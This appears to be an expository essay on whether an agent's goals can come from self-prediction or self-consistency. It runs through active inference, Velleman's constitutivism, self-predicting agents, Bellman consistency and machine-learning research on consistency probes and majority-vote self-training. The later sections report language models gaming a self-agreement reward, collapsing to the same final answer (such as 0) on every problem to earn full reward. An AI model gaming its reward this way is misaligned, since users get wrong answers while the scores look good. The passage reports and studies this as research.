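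The agent might also learn *g*. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics and tries to live up to this. When she finds that she is not very good at mathematics, she lowers the expectation, and the goal becomes an ordinary belief. They conclude that whether a state works as a belief or as a goal can change, and depends partly on how confident the person is of succeeding.

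The idea that a goal is a prediction the agent makes true may largely explain how people come to have their goals. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to give up a goal. A prisoner who loses all confidence that she will get out may come to expect life in her cell. Her prediction errors then fall, but that doesn't mean she was wrong to want her freedom, or that she would now be wrong to walk through an open door.

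An agent that holds *g* fixed can use it as a standard, but that standard did not come from making its predictions agree with its observations. If the agent lets *g* follow its observations without limit, it can reach agreement anywhere, including in the snow. Most creatures are in between, with some expectations that hardly move and others that adjust to them, and where they end up depends on which ones hardly move. If we swap Emmy's numbers so that *g*(cold) is 0.9, the coat becomes the worst of her three options, with or without the information term. She would update her beliefs about the window just as before, and the new goal would not be a mistake under either formula.

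## Can an agent's model of itself supply its goals?

In active inference, a goal is a prediction, but the theory works well only if the agent keeps this prediction separate from its forecast of what will happen. A more recent proposal is to find goals in the forecast itself. An embedded agent's world-model needs a self-model, which describes the agent, what it observes and what its actions do. On this proposal, the agent's goals are the events that are probable in this model only because the agent will act to make them happen.

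Suppose Emmy thinks she has a 95% chance of catching the eight o'clock train tomorrow, and knows she would have no chance if she stayed in bed. She also expects the sun to rise, but she would expect that whatever she did. Catching the train is therefore one of her goals, and the sunrise is not.

An advantage of this proposal is that Emmy can believe the forecast. She can know that her body temperature is 35°C now and predict that it will be 37°C in an hour, because she is about to light the stove. She doesn't have to overestimate her present temperature to want to be warmer.

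But Emmy also expects to wear down her shoes on the way to the station. This is probable only because of what she will do, and it isn't one of her goals. We could count only the events she acts in order to bring about, but then we would be using the idea of a goal to define a goal. The person who expects to drink too much, and asks her friends for help, hopes her forecast will be false. People also have goals they don't expect to reach, as most entrants in a national competition do. The proposal fits settled plans well but has trouble with these cases.

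### Goal-models

*On Goal-Models*, an online essay, develops the related idea of a goal-model, which is the same kind of thing as a world-model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The essay presents this as a rough idea, and its writer admits to not knowing exactly what a world-model is.

Utility functions usually score every possible world by a few simple features, such as how much people consume, whereas a goal-model describes one outcome in detail and may include little about the others. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral knows how its parts should fit together. She may not know whether she prefers a guaranteed second-best design to a 40% chance of a better one, but she can see what is wrong with her current drawing and correct it. In that case her preferences would fail the completeness axiom, but she could still build the cathedral.

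The essay compares this with a rocket that has locked on to a target. The rocket checks whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This works best near the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so she first has to choose between plans, and she needs criteria for that.

According to the essay, these criteria come from her identity. People think of themselves as good, successful or loved, and they choose goals and adjust their lives to keep these descriptions true. They also avoid evidence against the descriptions. A doctor who thinks of herself as careful can check her prescriptions twice, or she can avoid reading complaints. Both protect her picture of herself, but only checking the prescriptions makes it more accurate.

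One reader of the essay suggests that goal-models could help in an ontological crisis because they can record why the parts of a goal matter. For example, the forestry robot's goal-model might record that the trees were for shade. The robot would still need a source for that connection.

### Acting as a winner would

Another reader describes a working example, the decision transformer. Its designers train a model to predict what happens in recorded games, including the players' moves and the results. They then give the model a winning result as input, use it to predict the player's next move, and play that move. The system has no utility function and does not learn during play, but it plays decently.

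A model that predicts a player's move given that the player wins can also favor a worse move. Suppose 90% of the recorded players made a safe move, which won half the time, and 10% made a bold move, which won 80% of the time. In a hundred games, the safe players won 45 and the bold players won 8. Given a win, the model therefore predicts the safe move with probability 45/53, or about 0.85, because most winners made that move, even though the bold move is more likely to win.

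The model's choices also depend on its predictions of later moves. If the recorded players usually blundered after a good opening, the model will avoid that opening, even if it could have played the rest well.

The model does not represent causality either. Suppose it learns from the records of surgeons who operated only when a scan showed that surgery would help. If the model isn't given the scans, it learns that patients who have surgery tend to recover, and it may recommend surgery for a patient who would be better off without it.

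In this system, a prediction about an agent's behaviour produces purposeful action, but the purpose comes from whoever tells the model that the player will win. If they told it that the player would lose, the same model would predict and play a loser's moves.

### Two predictions that come true

A person's prediction about what she will do can also help make it true. Suppose Emmy spends each Saturday either climbing, which is worth 5, or reading at home, which is worth 4. If she acts against her prediction, she loses 3, because she has prepared for the wrong activity and finds her behaviour confusing.

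| | She climbs | She reads |
|---|---|---|
| She predicted climbing | 5 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| She predicted reading | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |

Climbing is Emmy's best choice if she predicts that she will climb, and reading is her best choice if she predicts that she will read. In both cases her prediction comes true, and her model, value estimates and behaviour all agree. But if she predicts reading, she gets 4 every week when she could have had 5.

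Her prediction can be uncertain. Let *p* be the probability she gives to climbing, and suppose she loses 3 times the probability she gave to the activity she doesn't choose. Climbing is then worth 5 − 3(1 − *p*) and reading is worth 4 − 3*p*, which are equal when *p* is 1/3. If Emmy starts at 0.4, she goes climbing and becomes more confident that she is a climber, but if she starts at 0.3, she stays at home and becomes more confident that she is a reader. Because each choice strengthens the prediction that led to it, the effect of a small difference in her starting probability can last for years.

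There is a third consistent state. If *p* is 1/3, Emmy can leave the choice to a device that picks climbing with probability 1/3. Her prediction is then accurate, and each activity is worth 3, which is less than she would get by settling on either one.

The reading Emmy would go climbing if the penalty for breaking a prediction were smaller. With a penalty of only 0.5, climbing would still be worth 4.5 to her, more than the 4 she gets from staying at home. She would also switch to climbing if she looked further ahead. If one Saturday of climbing is enough to change her prediction, then over *n* Saturdays she gets 5*n* − 3 by switching and 4*n* by staying at home, so switching is better when *n* is more than 3.

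These escapes depend on the numbers 5 and 4, which don't come from her predictions. If we swap them, both predictions are still self-fulfilling, but reading becomes the better activity. If we set them both to zero, so that Emmy cares only about matching her prediction, she gets 0 if she does what she predicted and −3 if she doesn't. She then has a reason to do what she predicted, but no reason to predict one activity rather than the other.

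### Choosing between identities

A commenter on *On Goal-Models* raised this problem for identities, asking what makes some self-fulfilling prophecies preferable to others if people choose their own. The reply was that some fit better with a person's earlier identities, which ultimately go back to whatever gave her neurochemical rewards. Once she has built up enough of an identity, it can withstand a great deal of punishment, and some people hold on to theirs even under torture. Another commenter added loyalty to a group with similar values, and sunk costs, such as those of a mathematician who would have to learn a new field from scratch.

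This account plausibly explains why people keep their identities, but it explains less well which ones they should prefer. If Emmy has read every Saturday for ten years, reading fits her earlier identities better than climbing does, but she is still missing out on climbing, the better activity. Fit with earlier identities also can't explain her first identity, since there were none before it.

Past reward can explain an agent's first model of itself. But reward is a signal from the agent's body and depends on what happened to the agent. A boy whose classmates laughed whenever he humiliated someone may grow into a man who thinks of himself as a wit and behaves accordingly. His identity fits his past and the rewards in it. He could know all this and still wonder whether to keep behaving that way.

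### Doing what makes sense

The philosopher David Velleman's theory of action offers a different way to choose between predictions. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2004), he writes that an agent wants to know what she is doing, so she does nothing until she knows that she is going to do it. She is also inclined to do what she thinks she will do. Her thought that she is about to walk home therefore helps cause the walk, and so it counts as knowledge.

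Velleman uses "knowledge" to mean a description that explains an action by connecting it with the agent's motives and circumstances. On his view, a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense. For example, "because I'm happy" explains why someone is whistling, even though she isn't whistling to achieve anything. A man in a shop might truthfully describe himself as buying shoes he doesn't need. This description makes his behaviour harder to understand, so it gives him a reason against buying them.

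In *Symposium on How We Get Along* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014), Velleman gives the example of someone who sobs uncontrollably and then settles down to have a good cry. At first the crying happens to her. Later she knows what she is crying about, sees that it makes sense to cry, and keeps crying partly for that reason. He compares her to an improvising actor who plays herself, with her own feelings, in her real situation.

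Her main motive is grief, and the wish to make sense can only reinforce it or hold it back. Velleman compares this wish to efficiency, which a person can pursue only by doing something else efficiently.

This theory gives Emmy more guidance than bare self-prediction could. If she loves climbing and knows it, a Saturday on the cliffs is easier for her to understand than another one on the sofa, so climbing is the better prediction to fulfil. But the theory supports climbing because she already loves it, and would support reading if she loved reading more. Likewise, Ada and Ben both understand perfectly well why they turned their switches, Ada to "heat" and Ben to "cool".

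Velleman also hopes that the aim of making sense, if every agent must have it, can support reasons that apply to everyone. The philosopher Phil Clark objects that the aim may not be shared at all. Someone looking for her keys wants to find her keys, and someone looking for her dog wants to find her dog, but there needn't be one thing that all searchers want to find. Likewise, each action might come with its own aim of making sense of that action.

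Velleman answers that a person choosing between several actions does not yet have a particular one to make sense of, so she has only the general aim of doing whichever makes more sense. This seems right, but it does not answer another of Clark's points. Even if all agents want to understand themselves, what they find intelligible might always depend on desires they happen to have.

Velleman also argues that people who have to make sense to one another will develop shared ways of life that come to look like moralities over time. Clark notes that this could happen without any reason independent of people's desires. Living together might simply change their desires. If so, the moral content comes from life among other people, and an agent living alone could not get it by making sense to herself.

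### Why be an agent?

Velleman's view belongs to a family called constitutivism, which derives norms from what it takes to be an agent. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objected that people might not care about being agents. He imagined a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim that agents are supposed to have. If we tell her that she is not really acting, she can reply that she is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". Enoch directed the example at Christine Korsgaard's version of constitutivism, in which agents aim to constitute themselves, but it works equally well against Velleman's version, in which they aim to make sense.

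The objection relies on a comparison with games. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they give you no reason to play. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only those who have some reason to be agents, and that reason must come from outside the rules.

Velleman had considered this kind of question two years earlier. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is thinking about what to do, and so is already an agent. She can stop being one, for instance by dozing off, but deciding to stop is itself an exercise of agency.

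*Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) uses this to reply to Enoch. A chess player can leave the board to consider whether chess is worth playing, but she is still an agent while she considers it. Asking for a reason to be an agent is also something agents do. So a shmagent cannot argue about agency from outside it, although someone can argue about chess without playing it. There may be creatures that are indifferent to reasons, but if one of them made the sounds of Enoch's objection, it would be no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting it.

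Enoch allows that agency may be impossible to leave, but suggests that a person could still take part half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero replies that this objection also works only for games. Someone who merely goes through the motions of chess isn't playing chess, but someone who pretends to be an agent does so on purpose, and acting on purpose makes her an agent.

Ferrero makes a good case that nobody can argue against agency without taking part in it, but this doesn't protect Velleman's more specific claim that agents aim to make sense to themselves. By "agency" Ferrero means the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, and a critic could do all of this while denying that being intelligible is one of her aims. Ferrero also notes that agency might not be able to justify itself, even though all reflection on it takes place within it. Velleman concedes that someone who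 cannot step back from the drive to understand himself need not approve of it. He suggests that people accept the norm of making sense because it supports something they were already doing and makes them do it more consistently.

Other defenders deny that constitutivists need to give anyone a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Similarly, parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had a good reason to become parents. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that both sides mistake the source of the norm's authority, which does not depend on agency validating itself.

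If one of these defences succeeds, Emmy cannot dismiss the aim of making sense, but she would still need to know what to do on Saturday. The dispute with Enoch is about whether the aim has authority over her. Ferrero deliberately leaves aside how much anyone could derive from the aim.

### Agents that learn what they will do

Meulemans and colleagues work out how a self-predicting agent would learn. The agent considers many possible universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour. It gives each universe λ a weight *w* and averages over them to get a probability ρ for whatever comes next. The part of ρ that predicts the agent's next action is its self-model. The rest predicts what the agent will observe after each action.

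When the agent takes an action *a* after a history *h*, it updates the weights even before it observes anything:

*w*(λ | *ha*) = *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*)

Suppose Emmy gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, she pulls a lever with probability 0.8, and pulling it gives a reward of 1. In the second, she pulls it with probability 0.2, and pulling it gives no reward. Her self-model therefore puts the probability of pulling at 0.5. If she pulls, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, so she expects a reward of 0.8. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the lever would expect 0.5.

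Learning from one's own habits makes more sense when the surroundings include agents who think alike, such as Broome's twins, though it may seem odd as a way to learn about a lever. Meulemans and colleagues chose this way of valuing actions partly because it lets such agents cooperate.

The formula doesn't work if ρ(*a* | *h*) is zero, which was the problem with the five-dollar bill. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Giving some weight to one universe in which everything is random is enough. If Emmy gives a weight of 0.01 to a universe in which she chooses between the bills by tossing a coin, taking the five has a probability of at least 0.005, and she can work out what would happen if she did.

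Some of their agents also use the self-model to plan. Such an agent considers each action it could take now and assumes that afterwards it will behave as its self-model predicts. It then picks the action with the highest value:

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[(1 − γ)*r*(*e*) + γ*V*(*hae*)]

This resembles AIXI's rule, but *V*(*hae*) is now the value of the future the agent predicts for itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. As the agent improves its choices this way, its self-model comes to predict the improvements.

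A bad self-model would make this kind of planning unreliable, as the procrastinating agent's false belief that it would press the button later did. Meulemans and colleagues therefore need a further condition, the grain of truth. Let ν be the true universe, including the agent. There must be some positive number *C* such that, for every history *x*,

ρ(*x*) ≥ *C*ν(*x*)

The agent meets this condition if the true universe is one of those it considers. If it gives that universe a weight of 0.001, then *C* can be 0.001. The agent's predictions then converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities for both its surroundings and its own actions. This holds even if the world changes and the other agents in it are learning too. Such an agent could not keep assigning a probability of 0.9 to pressing a button later while never pressing it.

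The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. If we add the agent's present way of acting to the possibilities it considers, its predictions change, and its best way of acting may become one that is not among those possibilities. If we add that one, the same thing can happen again. AIXI, which could not exist in any of the environments it considers, has a version of this problem. Meulemans and colleagues solve it with an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and they prove that such a predictor exists.

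The guarantee is about the accuracy of the agent's predictions, but the agent's own actions help determine the facts it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing the agent's initial weights or planning method may change what it does, and therefore which universe is the true one. An Emmy who always climbs and an Emmy who always reads could each meet the condition and come to predict herself perfectly. The theorem concerns histories that actually occur, so it also does not ensure that the Emmy who reads is right about how much she would enjoy climbing.

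These agents still receive their reward from outside, as part of each percept, and they value a universe by the rewards they expect in it. Meulemans and colleagues describe such an agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. Each possible action rules out the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves the most weight on universes with high rewards.

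This comes close to the proposal that goals are events an agent makes probable by acting. But the self-model only predicts what the agent will do, and the rewards determine which events it tries to make probable. If we replaced every reward *r* with 1 − *r*, the agent would steer towards the universes it had been avoiding. It would learn to predict its new behaviour just as accurately, as long as it still met the grain-of-truth condition.

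## Can an agent be consistent, fit its observations and still be wrong?

Besides predicting its surroundings and itself, an agent that learns from reward usually estimates how much reward it will get in the long run from each possible state. These value estimates can agree perfectly with the agent's model and still be far from the true values.

### An equation with too many solutions

Let *v* be a robot's value estimate for its present state. The estimate is consistent with the robot's model when

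*v* = *r* + γ*v*′

Here *r* is the reward the model predicts for this step, and *v*′ is the value estimate for the next state. The discount γ sets how much the future counts, as it did for the self-predicting agents. Computer scientists call this the Bellman equation.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot stays in one room that gives the same reward at every step. The state never changes, so *v*′ equals *v*, and the equation becomes *v* = *r* + 0.9*v*, or *v* = 10*r*. If the model predicts a reward of 0 at every step, the robot's estimate should be 0. If it predicts a reward of 1, the estimate should be 10. Both pairs of reward and estimate satisfy the equation, whatever the actual reward is. If the actual reward is 0.3 a step, the true value is 3, so the first estimate is 3 too low and the second is 7 too high. The robot could not discover either error by comparing its estimate with its model.

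The equation also allows any values when there are several states. Suppose the robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and we pick values for them at random, say 7 for the kitchen and 2 for the hall. These values are consistent with a model that predicts a reward of 7 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.2 in the kitchen and 2 − 0.9 × 7 = −4.3 in the hall. We can find a matching reward model for any other values by the same subtraction. The robot can use the equation to work out values from rewards, or rewards from values, but it has to get one of them from somewhere else.

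### What observation rules out

Once the robot in the single room receives a reward of 0.3, it knows that both models were wrong. If it corrects *r* to 0.3, consistency requires *v* to be 3, which is correct. Consistency is useful here because correcting one part of the robot's beliefs leads it to correct the others.

But the robot collects evidence only about the places it visits. Suppose a second room, which the robot has never visited, gives a reward of 1 per step. A model that predicts 0 for that room fits the robot's records as well as a model that predicts 1, and each has a consistent value estimate. A robot with the pessimistic model values staying at 3 and moving at 0, when moving is actually worth 10. It therefore stays where it is and never receives a reward that contradicts its model.

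A robot with the optimistic model compares 3 with 10, goes to the second room and finds that it was right. If the room had given it nothing, the robot would have learned that too and gone back. An agent that overrates a place tends to go there and discover its mistake, but one that underrates a place may stay away forever. The Emmy who reads every Saturday may be underrating climbing, and an agent in a dark room may be underrating everything outside.

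The robot can't learn what its discount should be from any record of rewards, either. Suppose a third room gives a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1 at any discount. With γ = 0.9, the room that gives 0.3 a step is worth 3, so the robot prefers it. With γ = 0.5, that room is worth only 0.6, so the robot prefers the third room. Two robots with these discounts could predict every reward correctly and still choose different rooms.

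### The isolation objection

Philosophers have found a similar gap in coherence theories of knowledge, which say that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. According to the isolation objection, a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world, because fitting together is only a relation among the beliefs.

Suppose the castaway cuts a notch in a tree every morning to keep track of the date, but once slept through two days with a fever and didn't notice. Her calendar, her diary and her plans for Sunday all agree, but they are all off by two days. They also fit what she sees, since the sun rises every morning whatever she calls the day.

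A defender of coherence can reply that a justified set of beliefs must also take in new observations. The castaway already takes in new observations every day, but she hasn't yet seen anything that would correct her calendar, such as a newspaper from an arriving ship.

### Two witnesses who agree

A better reply uses probability. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis pointed out that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, we have good reason to believe it, because their agreement would otherwise be very unlikely. Perhaps agreement among a person's beliefs or memories is evidence for them in the same way.

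Suppose the police have ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty, and two independent witnesses. Each witness names the right person half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. Both name Carl. If Carl is guilty, the probability that both would name him is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If he is innocent, each would name him with probability 0.5/9, or about 0.056, so the probability that both would is about 0.0031. By Bayes's rule, the probability that Carl is guilty is now

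(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0031) = 0.9

One witness would have raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, so the agreement of the second makes a big difference.

Now suppose each witness is right only one time in ten, which is no better than chance. Each would name Carl with probability 0.1 whether or not he was guilty. Their agreement is equally unlikely either way, so the probability that Carl is guilty stays at 0.1. If each witness is right only one time in twenty, their agreement lowers it to about 0.02.

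Agreement can therefore strengthen evidence that the witnesses already provide separately, but it cannot turn worthless reports into evidence. Erik Olsson develops this criticism in *Against Coherence* (2005). A person who gives none of her memories any credibility on its own cannot restore her trust in them by noticing that they agree.

The witnesses also have to be independent. If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the probability that Carl is guilty stays at 0.5. Even witnesses who have never met can make the same mistake. Suppose Carl looks like a criminal, so whenever he is innocent and a witness gets it wrong, the witness names him. Each witness is still right half the time, but would name Carl with probability 0.5 whether he was guilty or innocent, so their agreement leaves the probability that he is guilty at 0.1.

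Even when witnesses are independent and better than chance, more coherent reports are not always more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a result of this kind in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson proved a related one. For example, suppose two towns each have ten equally likely suspects. In each town, one witness says the culprit is tall, another that he limps, and a third that he is left-handed, and exactly one suspect fits all three reports. In Northtown, each of the other nine suspects fits exactly one report. In Southtown, one of the other nine fits two reports and the remaining eight fit none.

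| How much likelier a witness is to report a feature if the culprit has it | Probability that the suspect who fits all three is guilty, Northtown | The same, Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Southtown's police have the better case if the witnesses are poor, and Northtown's do if the witnesses are good. The reports and the suspects are the same in both rows, so we can't tell which case is stronger from any measure of how well the reports fit together unless we also know how good the witnesses are.

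The calculation works because there is a fact about who committed the crime, and the witnesses have some ability to detect it. It is less clear how to apply the calculation to Ada's wish for a warm room, because we would have to say what the wish is a report of before we could ask how reliable it is.

### Training a model and its values to agree

Computer scientists have tested whether training a system to be more consistent also makes it more accurate. They use questions with checkable answers, such as how much reward a game will give or whether a calculation is correct. The experiments test factual answers and value estimates, not the choice of ultimate ends.

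In *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021), Gregory Farquhar, Kate Baumli and colleagues trained agents to make their models and value estimates agree. Dyna, an older method, changes only the value estimates to match the model, but they tried changing the model as well.

Suppose an agent values its present state at 4, but its model predicts a reward of 1 followed by a state it values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the right side of the Bellman equation is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the two sides differ by 6. Dyna and the "direct" update both raise the 4 towards 10. When the agent imagines several steps ahead, the direct update also adjusts the later states that the model predicts, but not the predicted rewards. The "reverse" update keeps the 4 and changes the model, for example by lowering the predicted reward. The "residual" update changes both sides of the equation at once.

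An agent that expected no reward anywhere and valued every state at zero would satisfy the equation without learning anything. Gregory Farquhar and colleagues therefore trained every agent on real experience as well as for consistency, so that it corrected its predictions using the rewards it received.

They first measured how accurately each agent estimated the value of a fixed way of acting in random worlds with 20 states and 4 actions. They then added the updates to Muesli, an agent that uses deep neural networks, and tested it on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and five Atari games.

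| Update | Value estimates in the random worlds | Sokoban and five Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Learned faster than an agent without a model | Made performance worse |
| Direct | Learned faster than Dyna | Learned faster than plain Muesli in all but one |
| Reverse | Made learning worse | Helped in several, less consistently |
| Residual | Did not help | Performed poorly |

When the agents in the random worlds chose their own actions, the differences were smaller, but the direct update still performed best. It also modestly improved performance across 57 Atari games and made the agent better at Go on a small board.

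Gregory Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the residual update failed because the agents drifted towards trivial solutions, such as zero reward everywhere. They did not confirm this, but it would explain why the direct update did better, since with that update only experience corrects the predicted rewards.

In another test, the agents started with inaccurate reward predictions. As these got worse, the direct update lost effectiveness faster than Dyna did. A bad reward prediction harms only the value estimates under Dyna, but under the direct update it also harms the agent's model of what follows what, which then harms the value estimates further. Training for consistency spreads both errors and corrections through an agent's beliefs.

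### A probe for consistent answers

A language model, which is a program that learns to predict text, may produce a false sentence because people often write it, even if the numbers inside the model contain information about whether it is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for this information without telling the computer which answers were true.

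They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the model's internal activity each time and trained a probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a probability that the answer is true. If *p* is the probability for "yes" and *q* the probability for "no", the training makes the following number as small as possible, on average:

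[*p* − (1 − *q*)]<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*, *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second part penalises probabilities near 0.5.

| Probability for "Yes, cats are mammals" | Probability for "No" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The last row is false, but it scores as well as the row above it. A probe that got every question wrong would be just as consistent as one that got every question right. Burns and colleagues therefore measured accuracy using whichever reading of the probe's answers was more accurate. They also suggest using statements joined with "and" to choose between the two readings without knowing any answers.

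Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true answers reached 83.7%. In another test, wrongly answered questions preceded the real ones. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe remained accurate.

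In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues doubt that consistency explains this success. They prove that any way of dividing questions into two groups gives a perfectly consistent probe. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and give "no" the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is never undecided, so the penalty is zero.

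They also prove that we can make any probe, however imperfect, give whatever answers we like without changing its penalty (under a slightly corrected version of the formula). To do this, we swap the two probabilities for each question whose answer we want to reverse, as in the last two rows of the table.

These proofs show that useless probes exist, but training might still find the useful ones. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the language model Chinchilla, using probes meant to learn whether a film review was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of them identified the added word with complete accuracy.

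In a more realistic version, they introduced an expert called Alice and added her opinion of each review, also chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third version, the text didn't give her opinion, but examples showed that she deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On questions about companies, nearly half the probes gave the answer Alice would have given.

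Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the second result might instead arise because the probe only checks whether two words in the text match. They also tested only the methods that existed at the time. But they argue plausibly that stricter consistency tests would have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what many different people believe, including political parties and superstitious people. Each of these sets of beliefs could pass a consistency test, so passing would not show which of them was true.

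The original probe did do better than chance, so something led it towards the truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues think it finds whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity. They found that it often gives the same answers as a standard statistical method that looks for prominent features and ignores consistency. The truth may have been prominent enough for the probe to find in Burns and colleagues' questions.

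### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A language model can also learn from its own most common answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, and gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it didn't. The model then learned from these rewards and moved on to new problems.

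At first this worked well. On two of the three sets of training problems, the model became about as good as one trained with the true answers, and its best score on new problems was roughly double its original score. On the third and hardest set, its accuracy improved for about 400 to 600 rounds and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped to its maximum. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's answers and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

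A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns as much of this reward as possible. This corresponds to predicting zero reward in every room.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the same failure. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and another asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct answers, 68.4 grams of sugar and a short formula for the speed, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. It received full reward because all its attempts at each problem agreed on 0.

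Voting can also go wrong on a single problem. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, and the model will learn to give it more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward eventually drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

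The 32 attempts are like the witnesses who all blame Carl. Even if no attempt copies another, they all share one model's biases. If those biases favour a wrong answer, more attempts make that answer more likely to win.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training a model on voted answers with training it on true ones, using problems from a mathematics competition. Agreement among the model's attempts rose much faster when it was trained on voted answers, but this extra agreement did not make it more accurate.

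Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training in time by checking the model's accuracy on a set of problems with known answers, amounting to 1% of the training problems. They could also take all the votes from the original model before training, so that the model could not change the standard by changing its answers. Finally, they could train only on the easiest third of the problems, where the original model was usually right or its attempts mostly agreed.

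The first remedy checks the model directly against the truth. The others depend on the original model being right often enough, but they prevent its later mistakes from becoming the new standard. In each case, something other than the model's current self-consistency limits what it can learn.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes another safeguard, checking whether the model gives the same answer when the problem is rephrased. In tests with three models, accuracy fell sharply under ordinary voting but stayed stable under this method. The safeguard makes it harder to score well by accident, but a model that answered 0 to every problem would still pass.

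*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) surveys later safeguards, including one meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes permanent. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers and does not independently guarantee that they are correct.

### Labels that predict one another

The most successful of these methods uses a richer kind of coherence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label thousands of claims as true or false. Instead of asking whether repeated answers to one question agreed, they asked how well the model could predict each label from all the others. If *y* is a label and *x* is the claim it belongs to, they add up

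ln *P*(*y* | *x*, all the other labelled claims)

over the whole set. The total is high if the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness.

This measure also has a trivial solution, which is to label every claim "true". Suppose there are 100 claims, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 when the labels are accurate. The total log probability is 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5. If every label is "true", the model might assign each one a probability of 0.99, for a better total of −1.0.

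To prevent this, Wen and colleagues added simple rules of logic. Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. They subtract a penalty from the score for each contradiction. The penalty alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them as it goes. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to get out of a bad start.

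They then trained the model on the labels it had produced, and compared it with a model trained on labels supplied from outside.

| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy of Burns and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
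| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct answers in the first two tasks and the judgements of individual people in the third. The results seemed so good that Wen and colleagues first suspected they had trained on the true labels by accident. They repeated the work with files that contained no labels, and one member of the team reproduced the results independently with different software.

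The rules of logic mattered most in the third task. Without them, the program almost always gave every comparison the same label. In the second task, removing the rules rarely had this effect and made the results only moderately worse. Starting with eight wrong labels also reduced accuracy only moderately, because the program could correct them later.

So coherence can lead a model to accurate answers, but the rules of logic cannot explain how. One of Wen and colleagues' examples contains four claims. The first says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second says the reverse. The third and fourth make the same two claims about cheating on a programming test and writing correct code. The labels "false, true, false, true" are consistent, but so are "true, false, true, false", under which lying and cheating are more harmless. The program selects the first set because the model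 has already learned from human writing what people mean by "harmless".

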